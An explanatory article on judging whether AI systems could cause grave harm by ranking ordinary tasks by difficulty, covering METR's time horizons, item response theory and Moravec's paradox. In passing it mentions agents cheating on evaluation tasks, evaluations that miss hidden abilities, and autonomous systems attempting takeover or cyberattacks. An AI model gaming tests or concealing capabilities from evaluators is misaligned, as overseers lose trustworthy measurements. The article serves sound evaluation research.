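# Ranking tasks by difficulty to judge dangerous AI capabilities

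## The inference from ordinary tasks to dangerous ones

Ranking tasks by difficulty is a common way to judge how close an artificial intelligence (AI) system is to being able to cause grave harm. Nobody can test this by letting a system attack a power grid or release a pathogen, so people look at how it does on ordinary tasks, such as playing a game or repairing software, and infer how it would do on dangerous ones.

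People commonly use this reasoning to draw reassurance from a system's failures or alarm from its successes. They may argue that a system that loses its way in a Pokémon game could not seize power, because seizing power is surely harder than Pokémon. They may also argue that a system that repairs faults in large programs could break into a company's network, because breaking in is surely no harder.

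Yann LeCun, then a senior AI researcher at Meta, gave an example of the reassuring form of this inference in 2024. A researcher leaving OpenAI had called for urgent work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. LeCun replied that the field first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat", according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. He argued that cats have a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some reasoning and a capacity for planning. He did not rule out human-level AI but, according to TechSpot, thought it would not come from more advanced language models, which learn to predict text.

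AI developers have built both forms into their safety procedures. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual steps at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks (tests that stand in for the harm) and try to get the model to complete them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as withholding it from release. If it fails, the developer treats it as safe to deploy.

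Both forms rely on the rule that a system that can do the harder of two tasks can also do the easier one. The alarming form applies this rule directly, while the reassuring form uses its consequence that a system that can't do the easier task can't do the harder one either. Success at a task easier than the dangerous one, or failure at a harder one, doesn't show whether the system can do the dangerous task. For example, a system that summarises emails well but cannot prove a famous conjecture may or may not be able to plan a cyberattack.

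### Terms

A *task* is a piece of work with a stated starting point and a stated standard of success. "Beat a club player in a one-hour game" is a task, but "play chess" is too vague to be one. *Difficulty* is how hard a task is to complete to that standard for a stated group of people or AI systems. A claim about difficulty means little without a stated group, because multiplying two eight-digit numbers without paper is very hard for most adults but trivial for a pocket calculator.

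*Ability* is a property of the system. A pupil who multiplies 17 by 23 correctly will probably manage 18 by 24, and arithmetic ability is whatever carries over from one problem to the next. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts a system's success across tasks, where having more of it always helps.

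An *indicator task* is an ordinary task that people use as evidence about other abilities. For example, people once treated skill at chess as a sign of general reasoning. A *harmful feat* is an act that would cause grave harm, such as cutting off a region's electricity by attacking its control systems. A *dangerous capability* is the ability to carry out a harmful feat or to substantially help someone else do so. A system that could guide an untrained person through growing a deadly virus would have a dangerous capability, even though it could not do the physical work itself.

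*Elicitation*, the prompting, tools and extra training that evaluators use to bring out a system's best performance, can change a result greatly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let input spill into memory where it does not belong. Other researchers then gave the same model a new harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and view of the task. With it, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

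*Propensity* is how likely a system is to attempt something, regardless of whether it would succeed. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate. It may well fail to persuade people even though it has the skill to do so.

### The premises

Both forms of the inference need the first four of these premises. A forecast that harm will occur needs the fifth as well.

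1. There is a sound way to measure difficulty.
2. The order of tasks by difficulty is the same for every system in the comparison.
3. The harmful feat has a known place in that order.
4. The test showed what the system can do.
5. The system, or someone using it, would attempt the feat.

The first premise is open to question because ranking tasks by the share of people who fail them can give a different order than ranking them by the hours an expert needs.

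The second premise, the common order, usually goes unstated. LeCun came close to stating it in February 2023, when he posted that AI would have to reach the level of a cat and a dog before it reached the level of a human (quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, 2024). But cats cannot summarise the news, as the Language Log post points out. Cats and language models can each do things that the other cannot, so no single order of difficulty fits both.

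As for the third premise, evaluators cannot run the dangerous task, so they have to estimate its place in the ranking. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring how far AI helps people to do harm, recommends safe stand-in tasks but concedes that results on them do not always predict what happens in real decisions. It proposes scoring how similar tasks are, and applying a finding to a dissimilar task only after the stand-ins have predicted results well on similar ones. Its example of predicting well is explaining more than a quarter of the variation (an out-of-sample R² above 0.25), which could leave nearly three quarters unexplained. The thresholds, meaning the levels of capability at which severe harm becomes possible, are also hard to test for. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes them as fairly abstract, and warns that turning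 them into tests takes an enormous amount of work on how the harm would come about.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that planning a biological attack or a complex computer intrusion rarely depends on one narrow skill; it takes reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. A system working alone fails if it lacks any necessary skill, but a competent human partner may be able to supply it. The same task can therefore rank lower in difficulty for a system with such a partner than for one working alone.

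The fourth premise is weaker for failures than for successes. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can set a lower bound on what a system can do but never an upper bound, because better elicitation might turn any failure into a success. The reassuring form needs an upper bound. A failure may also come from propensity rather than a lack of ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that likes red and has to pick the pot holding more money. With $100 in a red pot and $101 in a blue one, a slight bias toward red is enough to make it choose wrongly. With $200 in the blue pot, it chooses correctly despite the same bias, although its ability to tell which sum is larger hasn't changed.

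Successes also need careful interpretation. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a Second Thoughts essay on how to define useful tests of AI progress, attributes GPT-4's pass in the bar exam to memorised training material. It argues that the model lacked the memory and the reliable extended reasoning that legal practice requires. GPT-4 did pass the exam, but this did not establish that it had the ability people usually infer when a human passes.

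Only the alarming form needs the fifth premise. If a system cannot carry out a task, nobody's intentions will change that. Even when it can, harm still depends on a person or the system itself attempting the task. Barnett and Thiergart separate human misuse from a system acting on its own because the two cases require different standards of evaluation. For human misuse, an evaluator only needs to draw out as much ability as an attacker could, but a system acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

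A stricter version of the reassuring form needs no ranking. If the indicator task is a necessary part of the harmful feat, a system that truly cannot do the task cannot do the feat. Barnett and Thiergart set this condition for a valid proxy task, and LeCun's list of cats' abilities makes most sense as an argument of this type, in which a system that cannot plan cannot take over. The argument fails if there is another route to the same harm. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can rule out such routes for an AI system acting autonomously, because it might go about the feat in ways no human would.

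### What happens without a common order

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the second premise. Systems P and Q each have an ability of 6, and a system completes a task if its ability is at least as high as the task's difficulty for that system.

| Task | Difficulty for P | Difficulty for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Find the way through an unfamiliar maze in a video game | 2 | 8 |
| Repair a fault in a large program | 5 | 3 |
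| Break into a guarded network (the harmful feat) | 7 | 5 |

An evaluator knows the figures for P from long experience and assumes that they hold for Q. She gives both systems the maze, and only P gets through. On P's figures, Q's ability must be below 2, far short of the 7 that the break-in requires, so she clears Q and keeps a close watch on P. But P can't break into the network and Q can, because Q's ability is 6 and the break-in requires only 5 for Q.

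If she had used the repair task, she would have had a warning that the common order does not hold for Q, which fails at difficulty 2 but passes the repair task at difficulty 5. She still could not have identified the dangerous system from it, because P passes it too.

Real systems show reversals of this sort. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind convert a model's score *x* to a z-score, z = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the human average and standard deviation. On the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24, a z-score of 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, a z-score of −1.02. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so the gap between the two tasks shrank from about 3 standard deviations to 1.8 in one generation. Morris and colleagues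 offer these figures to illustrate the method, and people who enter mathematics competitions are not a cross-section of the public.

They call such a profile jagged, but add that it is jagged only compared with people. Accounts of an international expert review in early 2026 contain the same contrast. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that leading systems achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025, while heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions failures at counting objects and reasoning about physical space.

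### Difficulty, date and importance

Tasks can also be ranked by when a machine first completed them or by how much they matter. In everyday argument, people easily confuse these rankings with a ranking by difficulty.

The date when machines master a task depends partly on what people chose to work on and how easily they could measure progress. Chess has fixed rules, a small board and a clear winner, and a computer beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through moves. Second Thoughts contrasts chess and the bar exam, where machines often improved faster than expected, with driverless cars, where they improved more slowly. Using these dates to rank tasks by difficulty for humans would wrongly make championship chess easier than everyday driving.

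The opposite mistake is to assume that an order of difficulty predicts when capabilities will appear. Safety plans often rely on precursor capabilities, lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones and give warning. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some sequences are predictable. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they see no rigorous grounds for assuming this in general. Even a correct order may give no warning. Suppose an earlier version of system P had an ability of 4 and the next version had 8. Program repair, with a difficulty of 5, and the break-in, with a difficulty of 7, would then both become possible in the same release.

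The seriousness of an act is also no evidence that it is difficult. A system that already has access to a hospital's only copy of its patient records can delete them with a single command, while proving an obscure theorem can be extremely hard and harm nobody. The reassuring form of this inference is often persuasive because people feel that such a terrible act must be difficult.

### What a first success shows

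News of AI progress often reports that an AI did something for the first time. This shows when it happened, but may show very little about the AI's ability.

In 1984 Warner published *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* and promoted it as the first book written by a computer. The named author was Racter, a program by William Chamberlain and Thomas Etter that ran on a small computer with 64 kilobytes of memory. Henrickson (2021) pieced together how the book came about in *Constructing the Other Half of The Policeman's Beard*. Racter strung words together at random, following rules of English grammar and using some stored information about each of its 2,400 words. One passage begins: "Happily and sloppily a skipping jackal watches an aloof crow."

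Chamberlain selected the passages and put them in order, though his introduction described the text as unedited except for spelling. The artist Joan Hall added collages that brought together the scattered subjects of a passage. Chamberlain and Etter kept no record of the production, so nobody knows how much output they discarded. Henrickson quotes a writer who remembered a student project to imitate the poet e. e. cummings by computer. It printed about a bushel of poems, and he could recall one good line.

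The book may have been the first of its kind for a mass readership, but a team at the University of Wisconsin had already described a program for writing murder mysteries in 1973. Chamberlain himself said in *Getting a Computer to Write About Itself* that computer-written prose was nothing new. He also said that Racter was not artificial intelligence, because it learned nothing.

Second Thoughts uses Racter's book as an example of a "degenerate solution", one that meets the wording of a milestone without the skill the milestone was meant to test. "Write a book" set no standard of quality, no limit on human help and no required success rate. Anyone in 1984 who ranked writing a book as harder than holding a sensible conversation, and applied the alarming form of the inference, would have credited Racter with many abilities it lacked.

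Reports of a first AI cyberattack raise the same questions about how much of the work people did, how many attempts failed, and whether the system could repeat the attack on another target. The essay recommends waiting for several results across different fields before concluding that AI has reached a new level of ability. That is sensible for theorems and novels, but waiting is riskier with harmful feats, because a lucky success does the same damage as a skilled one, and an attacker who can easily try a thousand times may need to succeed only once.

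## Ways of measuring how hard a task is

Ranking tasks as different as chess and a cyberattack requires a measure of difficulty, which depends on what counts as success. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses at random, any player wins about a third of the rounds. Suppose that before each round, the opponent's next move appears on a screen, encrypted with RSA, a widely used method that nobody knows how to break when the keys are long enough. To win every round, a player would have to break the encryption, which is arguably much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a player who ignores the screen would still win about a third of the rounds.

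Encrypted rock-paper-scissors is trivial or close to impossible, depending on the win rate that counts as success. Guessing alone wins a third of the rounds, so a 33% win rate shows no skill, however hard perfect play may be. A player who decodes a share *q* of the moves and guesses in the other rounds has a win rate of *q* + (1 − *q*)/3. Winning half the rounds therefore requires decoding a quarter of the moves, and winning 99% requires decoding 98.5% of them.

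The same thing happens in real tests. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for AI agents, which are systems that can act, for example by clicking or running code, as well as answer. Its 108 tasks are long pieces of computer work, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. The best agent, which used the model Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. It scored 54.8% when the evaluators gave credit for partial progress.

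Once a standard is set, people measure difficulty by the share of humans who succeed, the time humans need, the price paid for the work, the success rate of AI systems, or the length of the shortest description of a solution.

### Measures that start from people

Examiners often rank questions by the share of test takers who get them right. This measure reflects every source of failure, including missing knowledge and tricks that people don't spot. But it can't distinguish between tasks that almost everyone fails. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand and proving a famous conjecture would both have success rates near zero among adults, although the multiplication needs only patience and care.

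Human working time separates some of these tasks, and its unit is easy to understand, but researchers usually time only the people who succeed. If one person in ten solves a puzzle in five minutes by spotting a trick and the other nine never solve it, the puzzle would count as no harder than a form that everyone can fill in within five minutes.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, has tried to combine the two measures. In its July 2025 study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR lengthened the human time for a task when it knew that some people had failed the task. People completed 72.36% of the tasks in the first version of OSWorld, so METR divided the times by 0.7236. The same correction would raise the time for the five-minute puzzle to 50 minutes.

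Dividing the time a task takes by the chance of success can change a ranking a great deal. For the AIME mathematics competition, METR assumed that the longest of the 15 questions takes five times as long as the shortest. It also estimated that a strong competitor has a 98% chance of solving question 1 and a 10% chance of solving question 15. If those are the shortest and longest questions, the correction turns a fivefold difference in difficulty into one of about 49 times. METR chose a competitor who scores about 10 out of 15, and a better one would have made the last question look easier.

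The success rate of OpenAI's model o1 on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, had no significant correlation with the price of the job. Price otherwise seems a reasonable substitute for working time, since clients usually pay more for jobs that take longer. The result surprised METR's researchers because SWE-Lancer seems to test much the same skills as other software benchmarks. Thomas Kwa, one of the main developers of METR's method, wrote in a January 2026 list of the method's limitations for METR that he still didn't know why. One possible reason is that clients pay for urgency or for the value of the result as well as for difficulty. For example, a one-line repair to a shop's payment page may be worth more than a week of tidying the shop's code.

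### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in March 2025, is the best-known measure of AI progress in human working time. A system's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that it completes with a 50% success rate.

METR starts with self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. It then pays skilled people to attempt them as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally work with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. They don't know the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less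 time.

METR combines the times of successful human attempts using the geometric mean. If two people take one hour and four hours, this gives √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while an ordinary average would give 2.5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked usable human times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, METR runs each AI agent on every task, normally six times, and checks the runs for cheating (how it scores the cheating also affects the horizon). Finally, it fits a curve that relates success to human time:

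ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a human time *t*. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. *α* is higher for more able agents, and the slope *β* measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Doubling *t* adds 1 to log₂ *t*, so it lowers the log-odds by *β*. At the 50% horizon *h*, the odds are even and the log-odds are 0, so log₂ *h* = *α*/*β*.

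Take an invented agent with *α* = 1.2 and *β* = 0.6, measuring time in hours. Then log₂ *h* = 2, so its 50% horizon is 4 hours. The formula gives these success rates for other lengths:

| Human working time | Log-odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 1.39 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 hours | 0.6 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 16 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

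The agent's 80% horizon is therefore only about 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. A slope of 0.6 is close to the average METR found on its own tasks. With a slope of 0.25 and the same 4-hour horizon, the agent would succeed at 62% of one-hour tasks and 38% of 16-hour tasks, so the human time would help little in predicting the result. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis when more than half of the models on it have slopes below 0.25.

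The horizon measures how long a person would take to do the work that the AI replaces, though people often misread it as how long the AI can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A manager can't safely hand every job shorter than four hours to an agent with a 4-hour horizon, since the agent in the table still fails nearly a quarter of the one-hour tasks.

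The estimates are also imprecise. Kwa gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon METR put at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The human times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The method is much better at showing how fast AI is improving on such tasks than at showing whether a particular system can do a particular four-hour job.

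Long tasks are a further problem. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more in its set from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

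### Two meanings of a 50% success rate

Two agents can have the same 50% success rate on four-hour tasks for different reasons. One might have an even chance of completing any task on each attempt, while the other always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest. If each makes five attempts at every task, the first completes about 97% of them at least once and the second still completes only half. The difference matters for harmful tasks because an attacker can often try again.

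Real agents fall in between. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same agent on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The standard formula, which treats runs as independent, predicts about 60%. Retrying therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests.

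A horizon curve doesn't show why success falls as tasks get longer. It may fall because every further minute of work brings another chance of a fatal mistake. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the same curve can also arise when the risk of failure rises or falls during a task, provided that tasks of the same human length differ enough in difficulty. Researchers need repeated runs to tell these cases apart, and preferably the same task at several lengths.

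### Why equal multiples of time are not equal steps

In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, checked this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with a flexible curve, *f*(log₂ *t*), and fitted its shape to the data, using the same shape for every system.

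The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks that take a person half an hour were on average barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A system whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

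To test the new curve, they used it to predict results on tasks left out of the fitting. It predicted better than a close variant of METR's formula on all twelve scores they used. Much of the improvement came from six systems with horizons of 2–15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction changes estimates of past AI progress more than estimates of the latest horizons.

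Nguyen and Fithian also discuss *construct validity*, which is whether a number measures what people take it to measure. Someone who wants to express AI ability in an outside unit such as human time should, on their account, be able to answer yes to five questions:

1. Do the tasks represent the real tasks that people care about?
2. Do one number for each task's difficulty and one for each system's ability describe the results well?
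3. Does the outside unit mean the same thing for every task, and have researchers measured it well?
4. Does it predict which tasks AI systems complete?
5. Do equal differences in it mean the same thing everywhere on the scale?

They assume that the answer to the first three questions is yes, though these are the ones most critics dispute. On the fourth, human time does well across METR's software tasks as a whole but badly on tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Because of the flat stretch in that range, the answer to the fifth is also no, unless the reader corrects for it.

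They then plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into time. Once rescaled, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability at these tasks even where its times are misleading. There were no data for tasks longer than about 30 hours. If tasks that take people between a week and a month are again all about equally hard for AI, a small gain in ability could let a system do tasks across that whole range.

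### Measuring difficulty from AI results

Researchers can rank tasks without measuring how long humans take by using how often AI systems complete them. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) did this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that place ability and difficulty on a shared scale. They estimated each task's difficulty from a record of which AI models had completed which tasks, then compared the scores for METR's tasks with the human times.

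A straight-line fit between the difficulty score and the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation. Each extra point of difficulty went with about 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three points harder would take a person about 11.5 times as long. Researchers can use this relationship to estimate human times for new tasks from AI results alone. Liu and colleagues also found that horizons double about every six months, much as METR had. Their result is only partly independent of METR's, because they used METR's human times to convert the scores.

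The main weakness of this measure is that it requires some successes. If every model fails at a task, there is no way to tell from the results whether the next model will solve it or none will for decades. For this reason Liu and colleagues left out the tasks in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest problems, that no model had solved. AI success rates also can't place a harmful task on the scale until some system has performed it, which is too late for a warning.

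### The shortest description of a solution

Kolmogorov complexity, a measure from computer science, can rate a task's difficulty before anyone has solved it. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A short program can produce a million repetitions of "ab", while a million random letters need a program about as long as the letters. No general method can calculate this length exactly, because there may always be a shorter program that no one has found.

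Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a variant by Leonid Levin that also counts how long the program runs:

*Kt* = min (*ℓ* + log₂ *τ*)

Here *ℓ* is the length of a program in bits, *τ* is the number of steps it takes, and the minimum is over all programs that give the right answer. The difficulty corresponds to the work of finding the solution by systematic search, which takes at most about 2^*ℓ* × *τ* steps, a limit that doubles with each extra bit of difficulty. If the best program is 20 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps, the difficulty is 20 + 10 = 30 bits, and the search takes up to about a billion steps.

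A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A basic computer has no short way to express "the kings and queens of England", but a language model does, because it has learned the list. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a language model as the computer and wrote the programs in ordinary words. One of his puzzles asks for the next items in a series that begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia", and its description is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The more predictable the description is to the model, the fewer bits it takes to encode.

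He gave a set of such puzzles to twelve language models. The models succeeded less often as the number of bits rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The method can rate puzzles that no system has solved, because the examiner starts from the answer and builds the puzzle around it. It can't rate harmful feats such as seizing power, because there is no tested recipe whose length someone could count. Anyone who knows only a long way to do something will also overestimate how hard it is.

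A commenter on Adam Scholl's *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), an essay about METR's method, proposed an informal version of this measure. A problem's difficulty would be the length of the hint needed to solve it by a system that can follow a chain of logic but isn't very clever. The commenter pointed out that finding the shortest hint would itself be hard.

### Easy for people, hard for machines

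The differences between these measures matter because tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for AI. METR checked this against nine existing benchmarks from several fields. The best systems of early 2025 had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, competition mathematics and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required looking at a screen and using a mouse and keyboard. According to Kwa's list of limitations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

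In some fields, human time or a proxy for it doesn't predict difficulty. On a set of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly when the video was under two minutes and 67.4% when it was 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which METR doesn't consider meaningful. METR's researchers suspect that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning, because a question about an hour of film may depend on only a few moments.

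AI agents have improved greatly at short computer tasks since then. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in a checked version of the first OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. The tasks in OSWORLD 2.0 take people a median of 1.6 hours, and they show that human time still only partly measures how hard a task is for AI.

One study classed a task as easy for humans if a skilled person would need less than 30 minutes and hard if they would need more than two hours. It classed a task as easy for agents if five AI models earned more than 70% of the available credit on average, and hard if they earned less than 30%. Of the tasks hard for humans, 76.3% were also hard for agents. But of the tasks easy for humans, 44.4% were hard for agents and only 11.1% were easy for them. More than two thirds of the tasks take a person over an hour, so the easy group is small and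 its percentages are rough.

One task included a pop-up window that moved around the screen. The agent took a screenshot, worked out where the button was and clicked there, but by then the window had moved. A person closes such a window without thinking, so the time a person needs for the task doesn't reflect this difficulty. Someone who used these human times to rank the tasks would have been mostly right about which ones agents would fail, but agents also failed most of the short tasks they were expected to complete.

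This is a recent example of Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly easily but struggle to match a one-year-old's perception and movement. The psychologist Steven Pinker summed it up as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, quotes both and suggests that people misjudge difficulty because they take their own brains as the standard.

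Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers would take a person weeks. Newman points out that the task takes only a few million very simple operations, and that a cheap smartphone can do more of these multiplications in one second than a person could in a lifetime. On Levin's measure, a few million steps add only about 22 bits. Evolution shaped the human brain for other work, such as making simple tools and living in complicated groups, and people find much of that work easy and don't notice how much computation it takes. Newman concludes that the better suited people are to a task, the longer AI will take to catch up.

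The paradox describes a tendency, and the OSWORLD 2.0 figures show that how hard a task is for humans still gives some information about how hard it is for AI systems. But the paradox weakens the reassuring form of the inference, because the simple task that a system fails often involves perception or movement, where human judgements of difficulty are least reliable.

### Whether kinds of difficulty share a unit

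Scholl objects to measuring all difficulty in hours, even for humans. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage. Scholl asks whether there is any sense in which Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand, persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine and discovering the laws of electromagnetism are all very hard, but for different reasons, and he doubts that any unit of time can measure all these kinds of difficulty.

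METR's definition of a task partly resolves this, because it covers only coherent pieces of work that people can't easily divide among themselves. Under this definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, and much of the canal is a short task that many diggers could share. The definition doesn't help with Shannon's and Amundsen's projects, which nobody could have split up in that way.

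In the discussion below the essay, one defender of METR compared the time horizon to scaling laws, which describe how language models get steadily better at predicting text as they get larger. Error in predicting text turned out to track many useful abilities, though nobody had to show from first principles that it would. On this view, the horizon only needs to be a reliable trend. A co-author of METR's paper argued that Scholl had described its checks on real-world relevance too narrowly. Scholl corrected a detail but still thought the checks were narrow, given that people were using the results to predict world-changing abilities.

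METR makes a more modest claim than the one Scholl attacks. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so it doesn't offer one number for everything a system can do. Kwa stands by the long-run rate of improvement on software and research tasks, but calls it fraught to speculate about what a horizon of months or years would mean. The two sides disagree less than they appear to about whether hours are a universal unit of difficulty. They disagree more about how well a trend on test tasks can predict when much more powerful abilities will arrive. Scholl compares this to using Stone Age canoeing records to predict the Moon landing.

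He also argues that benchmarks favour AI, because a task can be tested automatically only if someone already knows what a correct solution looks like, and developers can train their systems on exactly such tasks. METR's November 2026 update gives this some support. When METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the results useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ramez Naam (2026) makes a similar case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he finds that systems manage much shorter research tasks than the benchmarks suggest.

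Scholl does accept one inference from simple tasks to dangerous ones. He thinks it reasonable to guess that if current models often fail because they can't use a computer cursor, they can't yet improve themselves without human help either. The OSWORLD 2.0 results are a reason for caution about this inference, because GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to other programs, so it often didn't need the cursor.

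## What must hold for tasks to lie on one scale

Performance on one task can be inferred from performance on another only if the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every system, however difficulty is measured. The strictest version of this order is the Guttman scale, which the sociologist Louis Guttman developed for surveys in the 1940s. On this scale, anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one. Questions about height work this way. A person who is taller than 180 cm is also taller than 170 cm and 160 cm, so knowing how many questions someone answered "yes" to is enough to know which ones.

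If tasks formed a Guttman scale, both the reassuring and the alarming inference would be certain. But few sets of results could fit such a scale. Ten tasks allow 1,024 patterns of success and failure, and only 11 fit a given order. The results of just two systems can rule out every order, as those of P and Q did with the maze and the break-in.

Luck also affects real results, because an agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Guttman therefore accepted a scale if the order correctly reproduced about 90% of the answers. This threshold is too lenient for very hard tasks. If 95% of systems fail each of two tasks, predicting that every system fails both is 95% correct, even if the few successes follow no order.

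### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model in 1960 that deals with luck by predicting probabilities. It is the simplest form of item response theory and gives each test taker an ability and each item a difficulty:

*P*(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty, so the chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when it is one point higher and 88% when it is two points higher.

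This puts tasks in the same order of difficulty for every system, because a system's ability cancels out when its log-odds on two tasks are compared. If two tasks have difficulties of 0 and 2, any system's log-odds of success are 2 higher on the easier task, so its odds of success are e² ≈ 7.4 times as high.

| Ability | Chance at the easier task | Chance at the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 5% |
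| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% |

A system can still pass the harder task and fail the easier one. If it passes exactly one of the two, there is a 12% chance that it passed the harder one, whatever its ability. Researchers can test the model by checking whether this percentage is about the same for weak and strong systems.

On a Rasch scale, failing an easier task is evidence, but not proof, that a system will fail a harder one. Suppose half of all new systems are weak, with an ability of −1, and half are strong, with an ability of 3. Before testing, a new system has a 39% chance of completing the harder task. If it then fails one attempt at the easier task, the probability that it is strong falls from 50% to 6%, and its chance of completing the harder task falls to 9%. More failures would bring that chance close to 5% but no lower, because weak systems complete the harder task about 5%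 of the time.

### Tasks with different slopes

The Rasch model assumes that every task separates weak systems from strong ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model gives each task its own slope as well as its own difficulty:

*P*(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

On a task with a steep slope, a small gain in ability turns near-certain failure into near-certain success. If the slope is shallow, weak systems sometimes succeed and strong ones sometimes fail. Suppose task A has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 0.5, and task B has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2.

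| Ability | Chance at task A | Chance at task B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 2% |
| 1 | 62% | 50% |
| 1.33 | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 82% | 98% |

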